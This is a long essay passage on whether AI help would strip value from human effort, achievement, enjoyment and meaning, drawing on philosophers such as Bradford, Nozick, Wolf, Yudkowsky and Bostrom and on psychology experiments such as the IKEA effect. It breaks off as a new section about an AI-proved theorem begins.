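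The difference between difficulties that are part of an activity and those that only get in its way matters more when helping someone than when judging their achievement. Someone who wants to write poetry the hard way probably wants to struggle to find the right word, not to find childcare. An AI that took over the housework would leave the difficulty of writing in place, but one that wrote the poems would remove it. Many real cases are less clear, since carrying your own tent uphill might be part of climbing for one person and a chore for another.

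Hirji also denies that achievements must be difficult for the person who achieves them. A virtuoso violinist may play a difficult Paganini caprice with hardly any effort. Bradford answers that the performance is an achievement by the standards of violinists in general but not for him, although becoming so good may have been. Hirji thinks this answer is incomplete, because if the violinist hurt his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less despite having the same training. She counts as an achievement any competent activity that tests the limit of a characteristic human capacity, whether or not it feels hard.

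A review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related problem with the example of a poet who writes brilliant short poems in bursts of inspiration, with little practice. She seems to use very little willpower, yet it would be odd to say that none of her poems is an achievement for her. But the reviewer accepts that writing a dissertation has a value that getting the same knowledge from a magic pill would lack.

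These cases suggest that many people who seem to want effort actually want to become good at something and then use the ability. For them, effort is partly a means, but a pill that gave them the ability might not suit them as well. Hirji admires the violinist's ease because it shows how far the violinist has developed his skill, and someone who took the pill would have developed nothing.

### Whether people choose effort

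These philosophers argue about what is good, often from what people admire. People's choices are easier to test, and in most experiments people choose less effort. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* used a memory task called the N-back, in which people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item N places earlier. The researchers measured how much pay participants would give up for an easier version. Participants gave up substantial amounts, and more as N rose. In earlier work by Botvinick and colleagues, cited in the same study, participants named a fair wage for tasks that involved switching between rules, averaging $1.89 for frequent switching and $0.89 for less frequent switching.

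Yet people also do crosswords and Sudoku for no external reward, as *More Effort, Less Fatigue* points out. They treat effort as something to avoid, but sometimes seem to prefer it. Psychologists call this the *effort paradox*, after a 2018 paper by Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola.

Some people may choose an apparently harder task because it isn't harder for them, or because they don't mind the extra work. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* examined both explanations in two experiments where participants repeatedly chose between an easy task and a difficult one. Overall, they strongly preferred the easy task. In each experiment, some participants sometimes picked the difficult one, especially when they could expect a larger reward. How much the difficult task slowed a person down predicted how they responded to reward. This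 looks more like people taking on paid work that suits them than like a love of difficulty.

*Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* reports a stronger result from a number-sorting task. Most participants strongly preferred effort, and a quarter kept working even when it brought them no extra money. When asked why afterwards, participants said that the sorting was interesting, that they didn't want to sit doing nothing until the next trial, or that they were afraid of losing practice. The researchers add that the task may have been too easy for anyone to weigh the effort involved, and that some people may have wanted to impress the experimenter. Of these motives, only interest in the sorting is much like valuing the activity for its own sake.

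People can also value a result more after working for it, according to research reviewed in *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*. Some psychologists think that people are justifying the effort they have already made. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, participants seemed to do this when they worked for their own reward but not when they worked for somebody else's. The researchers suspect that friends and family might be different, in which case the limit might not apply to activities such as cooking for them.

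These experiments count against the idea that people like effort as such, but none of them involved an activity that participants had loved for years, and someone who dislikes memory tests may still love chess. A reader who commented on *High Challenge* had spent just over 1,000 hours playing the online game World of Warcraft. He attributed its appeal to clear goals, visible progress and steady rewards, and noted that poor players enjoyed it too. In the other half of *Games and the Good*, the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, someone could love a game that is hardly difficult.

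### What more knowledge does to a wish for effort

An AI working out people's reflective wishes would have to determine which of these likings they would keep if they knew more and thought more. Yudkowsky's banana example seems discouraging, since the man drops his elaborate scheme once he thinks of the teddy bear.

Whether he should drop it depends on what he wants. Suppose the banana is worth 10 to him and each hour of work costs him 2. The simple method takes half an hour and the elaborate one takes four hours:

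simple method: 10 − 1 = 9

elaborate scheme: 10 − 8 = 2

If he wants only the banana, thinking longer saves him three and a half hours of pointless labour. Now suppose that he also loves building things, so that each hour of building is worth 5 to him as well as costing 2:

simple method: 10 − 1 + 2.5 = 11.5

elaborate scheme: 10 − 8 + 20 = 22

He has learned the same fact in both cases, but it changes his plan only in the first. The numbers are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. Knowing a quicker way to get something gives you a reason to use it only if you would be glad to finish the work sooner.

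The discovery changes what he is doing, even if he carries on. Before he thought of the teddy bear, the ropes and sticks were his best idea for getting fruit. Now they are an unnecessary obstacle, and if he accepts it willingly, he is playing a game in Suits's sense. Some people would be happy with this, but others would feel silly. Another reader of *High Challenge*, who had written scripts to play the dull parts of an online game, noticed that an extraordinarily efficient method is called an invention in the real world and cheating in a game. Someone who liked inventing such methods might not enjoy ignoring his best one.

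"Thought faster" could also make some games too easy to enjoy. Noughts and crosses is fun until you can see every move ahead, and a person with many more neurons might lose interest in chess for the same reason. The enhanced person would need a harder game, but it isn't clear that this shows anything about the person who enjoys chess now, or that such a different mind would be a good judge of her efforts.

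Research on effort justification raises the possibility that a runner who says a miserable race was worth it is making up a reason to cover her regret. Her reason may then be like Fred's made-up reason for wanting to kill Steve, which Yudkowsky would have the AI look past. If she would stop believing the race was worth it once she understood how the justification worked, her reflective wishes would not include more miserable races. However, someone who always picks the easy option, but is always glad afterwards when circumstances force her into the hard one, might choose the hard one more often if she knew this about herself. An AI couldn't infer a person's reflective wishes from either her choices or her later satisfaction, so it would have to predict which of them she would stand by.

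### High Challenge

In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky makes fun of a prophecy in which machines do all the work and people play computer games instead. Games contain difficult tasks, so someone writes a program that takes over when the player gets stuck. Having one programmer make the game harder and another make it easier is wasteful, so programmers make the game easier from the start, and eventually everyone stares forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

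He thought the prophecy sounds good mainly to people who still have to work. He suggested "removing low-quality work to make way for high-quality work" rather than getting rid of work. He explained that with the cancer cure we want the world to be in a certain state, and are done once it is free of cancer, whereas with the race we want events to take a certain course.

One reader replied that people's memories are part of the state of the world, so a present state with the right memories should be just as good. But an implanted memory of a race would meet that standard even if nobody had run. Yudkowsky wanted real opponents, a real chance of losing, and no outside process that had already picked the winner. He allowed that runners can rely on their own abilities to different degrees. Nobody designs their own leg muscles, so in his view a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between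 their designers.

In the post, Yudkowsky's reason for wanting an active life doesn't depend on human nature staying as it is. He says that evolution built him to solve problems, but that this justifies nothing by itself. His justification is that he doesn't want to become more passive. CEV should take into account this kind of wish about what sort of person to be, but it is only one man's wish. A reader who had done well at World of Warcraft said that he rather enjoyed being idle occasionally.

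Another reader asked whether the journey needed a destination at all, since an AI could take care of any goal that really mattered while people enjoyed the journey. Yudkowsky answers in the post that there must be a true victory as well as true effort. Hurka partly agrees. He thinks that if two people go through the same complex process and only one succeeds, the successful one has done something better in itself.

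## The pleasure of doing things oneself

A man who spends a Sunday assembling a bookcase may find it easy. He could still be annoyed if a helpful neighbour finished it while he was at lunch, even if the shelves were straighter than his would have been. He can't be annoyed about losing the effort, because the job took hardly any.

Someone who builds his own bookcase may enjoy being absorbed in the work, may want it to be true that he built it, or may want to manage with what he himself knows and can do. These usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but a helper can take away any one of them and leave the others.

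A man building a bookcase stops enjoying it if the work becomes dull or someone keeps interrupting, but he still builds it. If a neighbour creeps in at night, takes the shelves apart and rebuilds them properly, the man is no longer the one who built the bookcase, even if he never finds out. If a voice in his ear tells him which screw to pick up and which way to turn it, he does build the bookcase, perhaps very happily, but he hardly relies on his own powers and couldn't build another one without the voice.

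Enjoyment is probably the easiest of the three for a helper to supply. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied people who become so absorbed in a task that they lose track of time and stop thinking about themselves, a state he called *flow*. In *Flow* (1990), he wrote that it tends to occur when a task has clear goals, gives quick feedback and is about as hard as the person can manage. People get bored if the task is much easier than that and anxious if it is much harder. A helper could keep someone absorbed by adjusting the task, as designers of computer games do. The task wouldn't have to be real, since a good flight simulator can absorb a pilot as completely as an aeroplane.

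### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished the pleasure of doing something from actually doing it. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While connected, you would not know you were in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares this version, in which you connect for two years at a time, with his 1989 version, in which you connect for life. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay behind, and the machine can include some uncertainty if you want it. Nozick expected people to refuse, partly because they want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them.

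In the machine, the man could have all the pleasure of his Sunday even though no bookcase would exist. Whether he would use his own powers depends on details Nozick left open. If the machine scripts every move, he does nothing. If it supplies only the surroundings and leaves the moves to him, he could really prove a theorem, since a proof needs only thought, but he could not really climb a mountain. A climber would therefore lose much more than a mathematician by entering this second kind of machine.

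Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go better or worse for them. The encyclopedia objects to one version of that argument. Most people want contact with reality, but that does not show that reality is valuable, just as most people wanting money would not show that everyone ought to want it. An AI following people's reflective wishes could do so without showing that reality is valuable. If people would still refuse the machine after thinking it over, the AI could not satisfy them with experiences alone.

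### What people say about the machine

Most people refuse Nozick's experience machine when researchers ask them about it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter description, and 71% of their participants turned the machine down.

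Many of the reasons people gave had nothing to do with wanting to do things themselves. About a third of those who chose reality in Weijers's survey ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had changed or ignored some feature of the example, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher said his girlfriend would be sad. So the 84% probably includes many people who would have refused out of love or caution and don't much mind whether they do things themselves.

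People may also refuse to enter an experience machine because they prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking about leaving the machine instead of entering it. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has taken place inside an experience machine, apologises, and offers to disconnect you.

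De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, to imagine learning that their lives were simulated and to choose whether to leave for their real ones. In the group told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave. Only 13%, or three people, chose to leave in the group told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. In the group told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, only half did. The encyclopedia quotes the 13% as if it were the general result, but it comes from the prison version, where people had a strong reason to stay.

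If people cared most about contact with reality, they should have chosen it about as often from inside the machine as from outside. De Brigard concluded that many of them were showing *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. This is probably part of the explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. De Brigard did not ask his students Nozick's original question, so his results, from American students in groups of 24, are usually compared with those from New Zealand students surveyed later. Weijers warns that some of the difference may come from the samples. Someone who leaves the machine also leaves everyone she knows. Basil Smith, a critic of the study, thought that this explained much of the result, and it is reasonable to want to stay with your friends.

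Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking participants about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, where he had most of his enjoyable experiences. When asked what the stranger should do from now on, 55% chose the machine. Weijers concluded that, with most of the bias removed, the example gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

Weijers changed the wording between two rounds of his survey in a way that bears more directly on doing things oneself. In 2011, he told participants that the stranger still made his own decisions in the machine and strove for his goals, and 75 of 124 people (60%) chose the machine for him. In the later round, the stranger only felt as though he was deciding and striving and "didn't really do these things", and 55% chose the machine. If participants had cared a great deal about whether he was really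 doing anything, the new wording should have lowered that share by more. But they were choosing for a stranger, and some may have read quickly past the phrase. A five-point difference could also easily be chance with samples of this size.

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasurable experiences, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is less strange than a machine, and it leaves people in the world. A man who takes it before starting on his bookcase still builds a bookcase, and he enjoys it more than he otherwise would. But he loses the link between his pleasure and how well the work goes, since he would be just as cheerful if the shelves fell down. Some of the people who accept the pill and refuse the machine may well care about really doing things but not mind much where their pleasure comes from.

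More people choose reality when they don't have to give up any pleasure for it. In a 2017 study by Richard Rowland, participants compared two lives that a stranger could lead, equally pleasant but only one of them real, and more than 90% said he should choose the real one. Rowland did not let them answer that the lives were equally good, so the figure may include people who had no preference. Even someone who was almost sure that only pleasure matters might pick the real life, in case reality matters a little. These limitations are a problem for philosophers who want to refute hedonism, but less of a problem for an AI trying to help people. A very capable AI could often arrange for people to do the real thing without giving up any pleasure, and then even a slight preference for reality would be enough reason to choose it.

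De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds his view. He repeats the case from status quo bias, adds that people may be avoiding risk, and points to users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning and fulfilment there. However, someone who designs a house in Second Life has really designed it, and other people can visit it and dislike her design. Although her life there isn't physical, she still does things in it herself.

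### Boxes and paper frogs

Some psychologists have measured what people will pay for something they made themselves, whereas surveys about imaginary machines only show what people say. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had some participants assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. On average, the builders offered 78 cents to keep their box and the others offered 48 cents.

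People may take little pride in assembling a storage box, so the researchers also tested origami. People who had folded a paper frog or crane offered about 23 cents for it, while other people offered 5 cents for the same models. Those other people offered 27 cents for models folded by experts. The folders therefore valued their own amateur work nearly as highly as others valued expert work, and they expected others to value it as they did.

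In a further experiment, participants built small Lego models, and the extra value disappeared for those who had to take theirs apart again. It also disappeared for people who had to stop assembling an IKEA box two steps before the end. They offered 59 cents for the box, while those who finished offered $1.46. Both groups had done almost the same amount of work, so the work alone can't account for the difference. The unfinished box was slightly worse, but the buyer could have completed it at home in a minute or two. A neighbour who helps by putting in the last shelf may therefore take away much of the value of building something oneself.

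Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood later found, in *When and how does labour lead to love?* (2018), that the effect appears in children at about the age of five. Among five- and six-year-olds, it did not depend on how much effort the child put in, and owning the object did not explain it. If adults are similar, having made something adds value apart from the effort involved.

These bids measure how much people value the object, though, and the man with the bookcase may care more about the afternoon he spent building it. Someone can also treasure a jumper she knitted even though she hated knitting it. She wants to have made it herself, and a helper could respect that by letting her finish, but she might be grateful never to knit another.

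### Working with an AI and then without one

Getting help with one task can make people enjoy the next one less, even when they do it alone. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four online experiments with about 3,500 participants, published in Scientific Reports as *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did a writing or brainstorming task typical of office work, such as drafting an email or a social media post, either with a generative AI system or alone. They then did a different task, which those who had used the AI did alone.

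Using the AI improved people's work on the first task but not on the second, which they did alone. On the second task they felt more in control than before, but they also reported more boredom and less *intrinsic motivation*, meaning interest in the task for its own sake. People who had worked alone throughout did not show the same decline.

People's interest fell as their control rose, which is odd if people simply enjoy relying on their own powers. One explanation is that writing an email is duller when you have just watched a machine write one in seconds. Another is that the AI had done the interesting part of the first task and left people to tidy up, so they were already bored when they started the second. On either explanation, taking the help away isn't enough to restore people's enjoyment.

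These participants were doing short tasks that researchers had set, for money, rather than something they loved, and their loss of interest might have worn off by the evening. A novelist with twenty years' experience who tries an AI for one chapter may react quite differently, and so may a child who has never written without one. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months or years through activities they had chosen, and record whether they kept the skill.

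### Which help takes an act away

Yudkowsky discussed relying on one's own powers in *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008). According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, a later repost for discussion, hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes. People today depend on tools they could not make and do not understand, and they read about discoveries that would have been more fun to make. Yudkowsky accepts that civilisation currently needs specialists, but he denies that the future has to continue the trend, because people with power to spare could use it to gain new strengths of their own instead of only to live efficiently.

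Readers of the reposting weren't convinced. One doubted that the ancestors had lived by their own strength, since men, women, children and slaves already divided the work, and pointed out that some people hate both reading and discovering things. Another asked whether you would rather have to make your own tools, or buy them from someone who makes them perfectly and get on with your life.

These objections succeed against the idea that doing something yourself means doing all of it, which nobody does. The man with the bookcase did not fell the tree or forge the screws, and a flautist who bought her flute still plays it herself. The important question is whether the help replaces the part the person wanted to do. For the flautist that part is the playing, while an instrument maker wants to do the whittling and might be happy for a machine to play the result. Help can also increase what a person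 is able to do alone, as when a teacher may supply nearly everything in the first lesson but leaves her pupil more capable by the last.

But even when someone does every part of an activity himself, help can make the result less his own. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky described living by your own strength as steering your own future, imperfectly, while understanding some of the connection between what you do and what happens. Powerful help can break that connection. In his example, an AI wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you the remaining $250.

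On one view, you made 99.975% of the money and the AI hardly helped. On another, the AI would have predicted it if you had been going to do nothing, and would have given you the whole million. Compare this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you are going to do:

AI that makes up the difference, if you work: $999,750 + $250 = $1,000,000

AI that makes up the difference, if you don't: $0 + $1,000,000 = $1,000,000

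AI that gives a fixed sum, if you work: $999,750 + $1,000,000 = $1,999,750

AI that gives a fixed sum, if you don't: $0 + $1,000,000 = $1,000,000

Working makes no difference to what you end up with under the first AI, but it makes a difference of $999,750 under the second. The second AI therefore leaves more of the outcome up to you, even though it gives you four thousand times as much.

The obvious reply is that the first AI has left, so if you stopped working now, you would have only $250, and your work seems to matter after all. Yudkowsky's answer depends on how the AI decided. Even the fixed sum would be suspect if the AI had chosen it because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. He admitted that this makes it harder for an AI to help people, since they would care about how it reached a decision as well as what it did. A commenter on the post suggested a simpler test of asking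 what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. Another added that the difference in outcomes should be proportional to the difference in what you did.

The commenters' test is easier to apply to ordinary life. Suppose the neighbour watches through the window, ready to sneak in and correct any mistake. Even if the man makes no mistakes and the neighbour does nothing, the bookcase was going to be straight whatever the man did. A climber's rope, by contrast, catches her if she falls but does not put her on the summit, so whether she gets there still depends on how she climbs. Help that only prevents disasters can leave nearly everything else up to the person.

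Merely expecting help can also weaken people. Yudkowsky mentioned that some children of very rich parents never become strong because a trust fund of a hundred million dollars leaves them little reason to try. Their actions still have effects, so their lives would pass the commenters' test. He noted that this doesn't happen to every such child, and that human parents can't plan a child's life in fine detail. They always leave some of it for the child to steer, which a much more intelligent helper might not do.

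### Knowing what one enjoys

The man with the bookcase may be wrong about himself. Perhaps he says that he loves this sort of job, but a recording of the afternoon would be mostly swearing. If he heard it, he might buy his next bookcase ready-made. Or he might realise that he had never enjoyed the building and only wanted to have built something, and so carry on building. In that case, an AI that measured only his pleasure would misjudge what he wants.

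People can also misjudge the things they make. Someone who learned how little outsiders would pay for her paper frog would have to stop believing it was good. She could still want to keep it because she folded it, and that wish doesn't depend on any mistake about the frog.

The opposite error may be as common. For *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre asked workers at random moments what they were doing and how they felt. The workers were in flow-like situations more often at work than in their free time, yet at work they more often wished they were doing something else. They may have been underrating their jobs, and an AI that granted the wish might leave them idle and restless. But they may have had good reasons unrelated to absorption, such as disliking having to be there. Learning how absorbed they were would help them judge the work, but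 they would still have to decide how much absorption mattered compared with the things they disliked, such as having a boss.

Habit makes such errors hard for people to notice in themselves. A woman who has cooked every night for thirty years may be sure that she would hate to stop, while her sister, who has always ordered in, may be just as sure that she would hate cooking. The surveys about the machine suggest that each might say the opposite if she had lived the other's life. An AI could offer each of them a month of the other's routine and see whether she wanted to go back. A month may be too short for the sister, who would spend most of it learning the basics.

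## Meaningfulness and being needed

If a machine took over the kitchen of a woman who has cooked every night for thirty years, she might miss being needed as well as the cooking itself. Her family had relied on her for dinner. She could take up pottery, and might find it harder and more fun than cooking, but nobody would go without anything if she stopped.

People sometimes describe this kind of loss by saying that their life has less meaning. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues that meaning arises when someone loves something worth loving and engages with it in a positive way. That means creating, protecting, promoting, honouring or otherwise actively affirming it, not just admiring it from a distance. On her account, a person's life lacks meaning if she finds everything she does boring and so loves nothing, or if she loves only smoking pot and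 doing crosswords, which Wolf thinks aren't worth loving.

Wolf distinguishes the fulfilment of doing what one loves from other pleasures. A roller coaster or a hot fudge sundae gives pleasure but hardly any fulfilment, while caring for a sick friend can be both fulfilling and miserable. Meaning also differs from achievement. Reading aloud to a dying parent takes little effort or skill, yet it may be one of the more meaningful things a person does. On Bradford's theory, a man who moves sand with tweezers has achieved something, but Wolf would probably see no meaning in it.

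In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill forever, and it always rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined them taking pity on him and putting a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would give Sisyphus a very good life. Wolf thinks his life would still lack something, because nothing comes of the work. She thinks he might even be worse off, because either he now sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or the substance has dulled his mind so that he can't compare it with anything better.

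A very capable AI could treat idle people in the same way. If Wolf is right about how the drug works, the AI would not be following their reflective wishes, because a Sisyphus who knew more and thought better would lose his enthusiasm for the stone.

Wolf's 2010 book of her lectures includes replies from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who think her account doesn't need a standard of worth. They argue that no normal adult would find fulfilment in spending a lifetime gazing at a goldfish. Haidt also worries that such a standard could wrongly dismiss people who breed horses. An AI following people's wishes wouldn't have to settle this dispute, just as it wouldn't have to in the case of the man with the tweezers. But if a horse breeder wants her work to be worth doing, evidence that it wasn't would matter to her whether or not Wolf is right.

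### Making a difference

Wolf's definition doesn't require anyone to need you. Someone can protect a forest only if something threatens it, so she would have nothing to protect if a machine guarded every forest. She could still honour the forest by walking in it and learning the names of the trees. An AI therefore threatens one part of meaning, making a difference that nobody else would have made, much more directly than the rest.

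Suppose a nurse looks after fifteen patients in a month, and ten of them recover well. If she had never taken the job, the hospital would have hired somebody a little less good, and seven would have recovered well. Now replace that other person with a machine that is as good as she is, and then with a better one, under which twelve would have recovered well. The difference she makes is the number of good recoveries with her minus the number without her:

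a human replacement: 10 − 7 = 3

an equally good machine: 10 − 10 = 0

a better machine: 10 − 12 = −2

She works equally hard and equally well in all three cases, but when the better machine is available, two patients do worse because she turned up. The numbers are invented, but the first line applies to most jobs today. Employers can usually find somebody else, so many people make less of a difference than they would guess.

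Wolf thinks that making a difference isn't enough to make a life meaningful. She imagines that Sisyphus's stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. He doesn't know or care, and she doesn't think it makes his life more meaningful. Making a difference may not be necessary either. Another of her commentators, the philosopher Robert Adams, thinks the leader of a plot to kill Hitler had a highly meaningful life even though the plot failed. But that man was at least trying to meet a real need. If he had known that a machine would kill Hitler the same afternoon, he would have had a much weaker reason to risk his life.

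Wolf also describes three things she does out of love: helping a friend get a sofa down two flights of stairs, staying up all night to sew wings for her daughter's butterfly costume, and visiting her brother in hospital. A machine could move the sofa, and the friend would probably prefer that. It could also sew the wings, though the daughter might like having a costume her mother made. The hospital visit is the hardest to hand over, because the brother wants to see his sister, even if another visitor would be more cheerful.

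### When leisure becomes unnecessary too

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI went well and human effort no longer served any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom considers the end of paid work, or *shallow redundancy*, a fairly superficial problem. People without jobs could fill their days with sport, art, conversation and hobbies, provided their education and culture prepared them.

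*Deep redundancy* affects hobbies too. Someone who jogs to keep fit no longer has that reason if tiny robots can condition her body while she sleeps. Someone who studies Italian in order to speak it could have an AI write the language into his brain. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* argues that many activities people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component. If so, people would keep up fewer activities than their present enthusiasm suggests.

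Even bringing up children might become unnecessary. Bostrom considers an AI nanny that is more responsive than any parent and has flaws of just the right kind. A father who insisted on doing everything himself would then be like the nurse whose patients do worse because she turned up. But in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says relationships are one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. If a robot replaced a parent and nobody could tell, something of value might still be lost, because the child's relationship with that particular person would have ended. This case is like Wolf's hospital visit, and it gives the father a reason to stay in his child's life, though not necessarily to do all the childcare himself.

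According to *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom's book has answers for people with increasingly strict standards. Anyone who just wants to feel good can have bliss, including an overwhelming feeling of meaning. People who think that would be cheating can spend centuries appreciating art and science, or drinking tea, which may stay enjoyable after Shakespeare has stopped being interesting. Those who want drama and a chance of failure can climb Everest without magical help, much as climbers today choose not to use a helicopter.

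For people who still want to be useful, Bostrom suggests *artificial purpose*, which an AI could supply by designing challenges or which people could give one another. In the review's example, Person A promises to be sad unless Person B climbs Everest, using technology to make herself sad if necessary. B can now save A from sadness, and A has helped B by giving him that purpose. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky and thinks that playing in a competition your community cares about would be more natural. For people with stricter standards, there are duties that a machine can't perform for them, such as keeping a religious fast or honouring a grandmother who wanted her own descendants to remember her.

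These suggestions may not satisfy Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning. As Hammerton describes it, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would fall short of this, but asks why loving and appreciating the good things around them isn't enough. He also thinks great beauty and pleasure might make up for any lost meaning. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning. Without such an explanation, it's hard to say whether someone with every pleasure but nothing useful to do would be better off than a tired nurse.

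### Whether the end of necessary work is a loss

Most discussions of this problem start from jobs, and many people dislike theirs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that we should hasten the day when nobody has to do it. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), an essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Harvey Lederman quotes Danaher alongside Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan. Luo couldn't find a job that left him time for himself, so he gave up, cycled to Tibet and back, and then read philosophy. His 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" became very popular with overworked young Chinese people.

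A year after his book, Danaher took a more worried view in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020). He and Nyholm argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful and that automation reduces people's chances of it. They model the *achievement gap* on the *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does harm and no person is properly to blame. In an achievement gap, something good happens but no person has achieved it. For example, a doctor who confirms tumours that software found has helped the patients, but she can't take much credit for finding them.

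The book and the paper are compatible if people can find achievement outside work, which is where Danaher looks for it in his book. He follows Suits in thinking that games could give people a purpose. Scripter argues in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that the paper conflates the weak claim that achievement gaps may appear with the strong claim that people will have fewer opportunities for achievement overall. The strong claim doesn't follow if doctors lose one kind of achievement while they and others gain time for many more.

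A person can also achieve something without being needed. A doctor who finds tumours by herself, when she could have used a machine that detects them perfectly, may achieve as much as any doctor today, even though her patients would have been fine without her.

Lederman grew up wanting to make discoveries, and he used to think that losing the chance would be an irreparable loss. He now thinks that what matters is what a discovery brings about. Alexander Fleming saved a vast number of people by discovering penicillin, and nobody would think his life was any worse if it turned out that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier.

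He takes the loss of *service*, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, more seriously. He considers service good in itself and thinks a world without it would lack something valuable. But he doesn't think that world would be worse overall, and he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because you can no longer be a hero. He compares the loss to the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife grew up. The dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge, from a time when chestnuts were a staple and people couldn't be sure of a meal. Older people there grieve for that way of life but don't want to return to it. He expects to feel the same about service.

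Jason Polak, who commented under the essay, thought it a sheltered view that people could live on projects they had made up. In his view, a few might manage, but most need to accomplish something that matters beyond a game. Lederman replied that academics may be worse at this than other people because they love their jobs so much. He added that he likes rock climbing although he isn't very good at it. Another commenter, who had been retired for over four years, was happy with films, video games and books.

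The disagreement is about how most people would react, and a few comments can't settle it. Retired people are imperfect evidence, since many of them can look back on a career and have grandchildren to care for. They also live in a world that still needs people to grow food, so none of them knows what it's like when nobody is needed.

### Minor characters

Feeling unneeded may be worse beside someone who could do everything. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky complains about C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children side with Aslan, a talking lion, against a witch. Aslan raises the army without them and defeats the witch himself, so the children aren't needed. Yudkowsky thinks the story would be better without the lion.

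Yudkowsky finds the same fault in Iain Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and mostly happy society that superintelligent Minds run for its human citizens. These people can get everything at home except the sense that they are useful, so the Culture sends missions to improve less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds don't need the humans for this work, since they could do it better and faster themselves. The humans "need to be needed", and he argues that people don't get a purpose from "cute little roles" somebody has set aside for them.

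Yudkowsky would like people to become more intelligent themselves, at a pace that suits them, and to decide later what other minds to create, including minds greater than their own. In the meantime, he wants any superintelligence to stay out of human pursuits, unless people are created whose emotions let them accept being outclassed. This is one of his reasons for thinking that the first superintelligence should not be conscious. Creating a conscious mind far above ours could not be undone, and might decide for everyone that humanity had handed over to a successor. He links this caution to CEV, which leaves such questions for people to settle.

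A reader of the post objected that if people can grow into Minds, somebody will want to do it immediately, and everyone else will then have a former neighbour in Aslan's place. The reader thought it was an odd moral position to slow that person down because others aren't ready. Yudkowsky's preference for growing gradually is easier to satisfy if nearly everybody shares it.

Another reader thought that people would still be useful to Minds because of what economists call comparative advantage, under which a country can gain from trade even with one that is worse at making everything. In an example from the replies, a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a human can make one of either. Every widget costs the Mind two gadgets, so a human who makes a widget saves it that much work:

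gain from the human's widget: 2 gadgets

share of the Mind's yearly output: 2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.1%

However, this assumes that the Mind is short of time. If it is instead short of materials, and can make far more from them than a human can, it does better to make everything itself. Even if it is short of time, someone who wants to feel needed may take little comfort from a tenth of one per cent.

Yudkowsky also denies that rescuing people could give life lasting meaning. As with the cancer cure, you help as fast as you can, and then you're finished. If the only point of life were to end suffering, there would be little reason to keep it going once suffering ended. This supports Lederman's view that the need for rescuers isn't worth preserving, but it leaves open whether people need to be useful in gentler ways.

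### A theorem somebody else has proved

Suppose a mathematician has spent six years trying to prove a theorem, and a company publishes a proof that its AI model has found.

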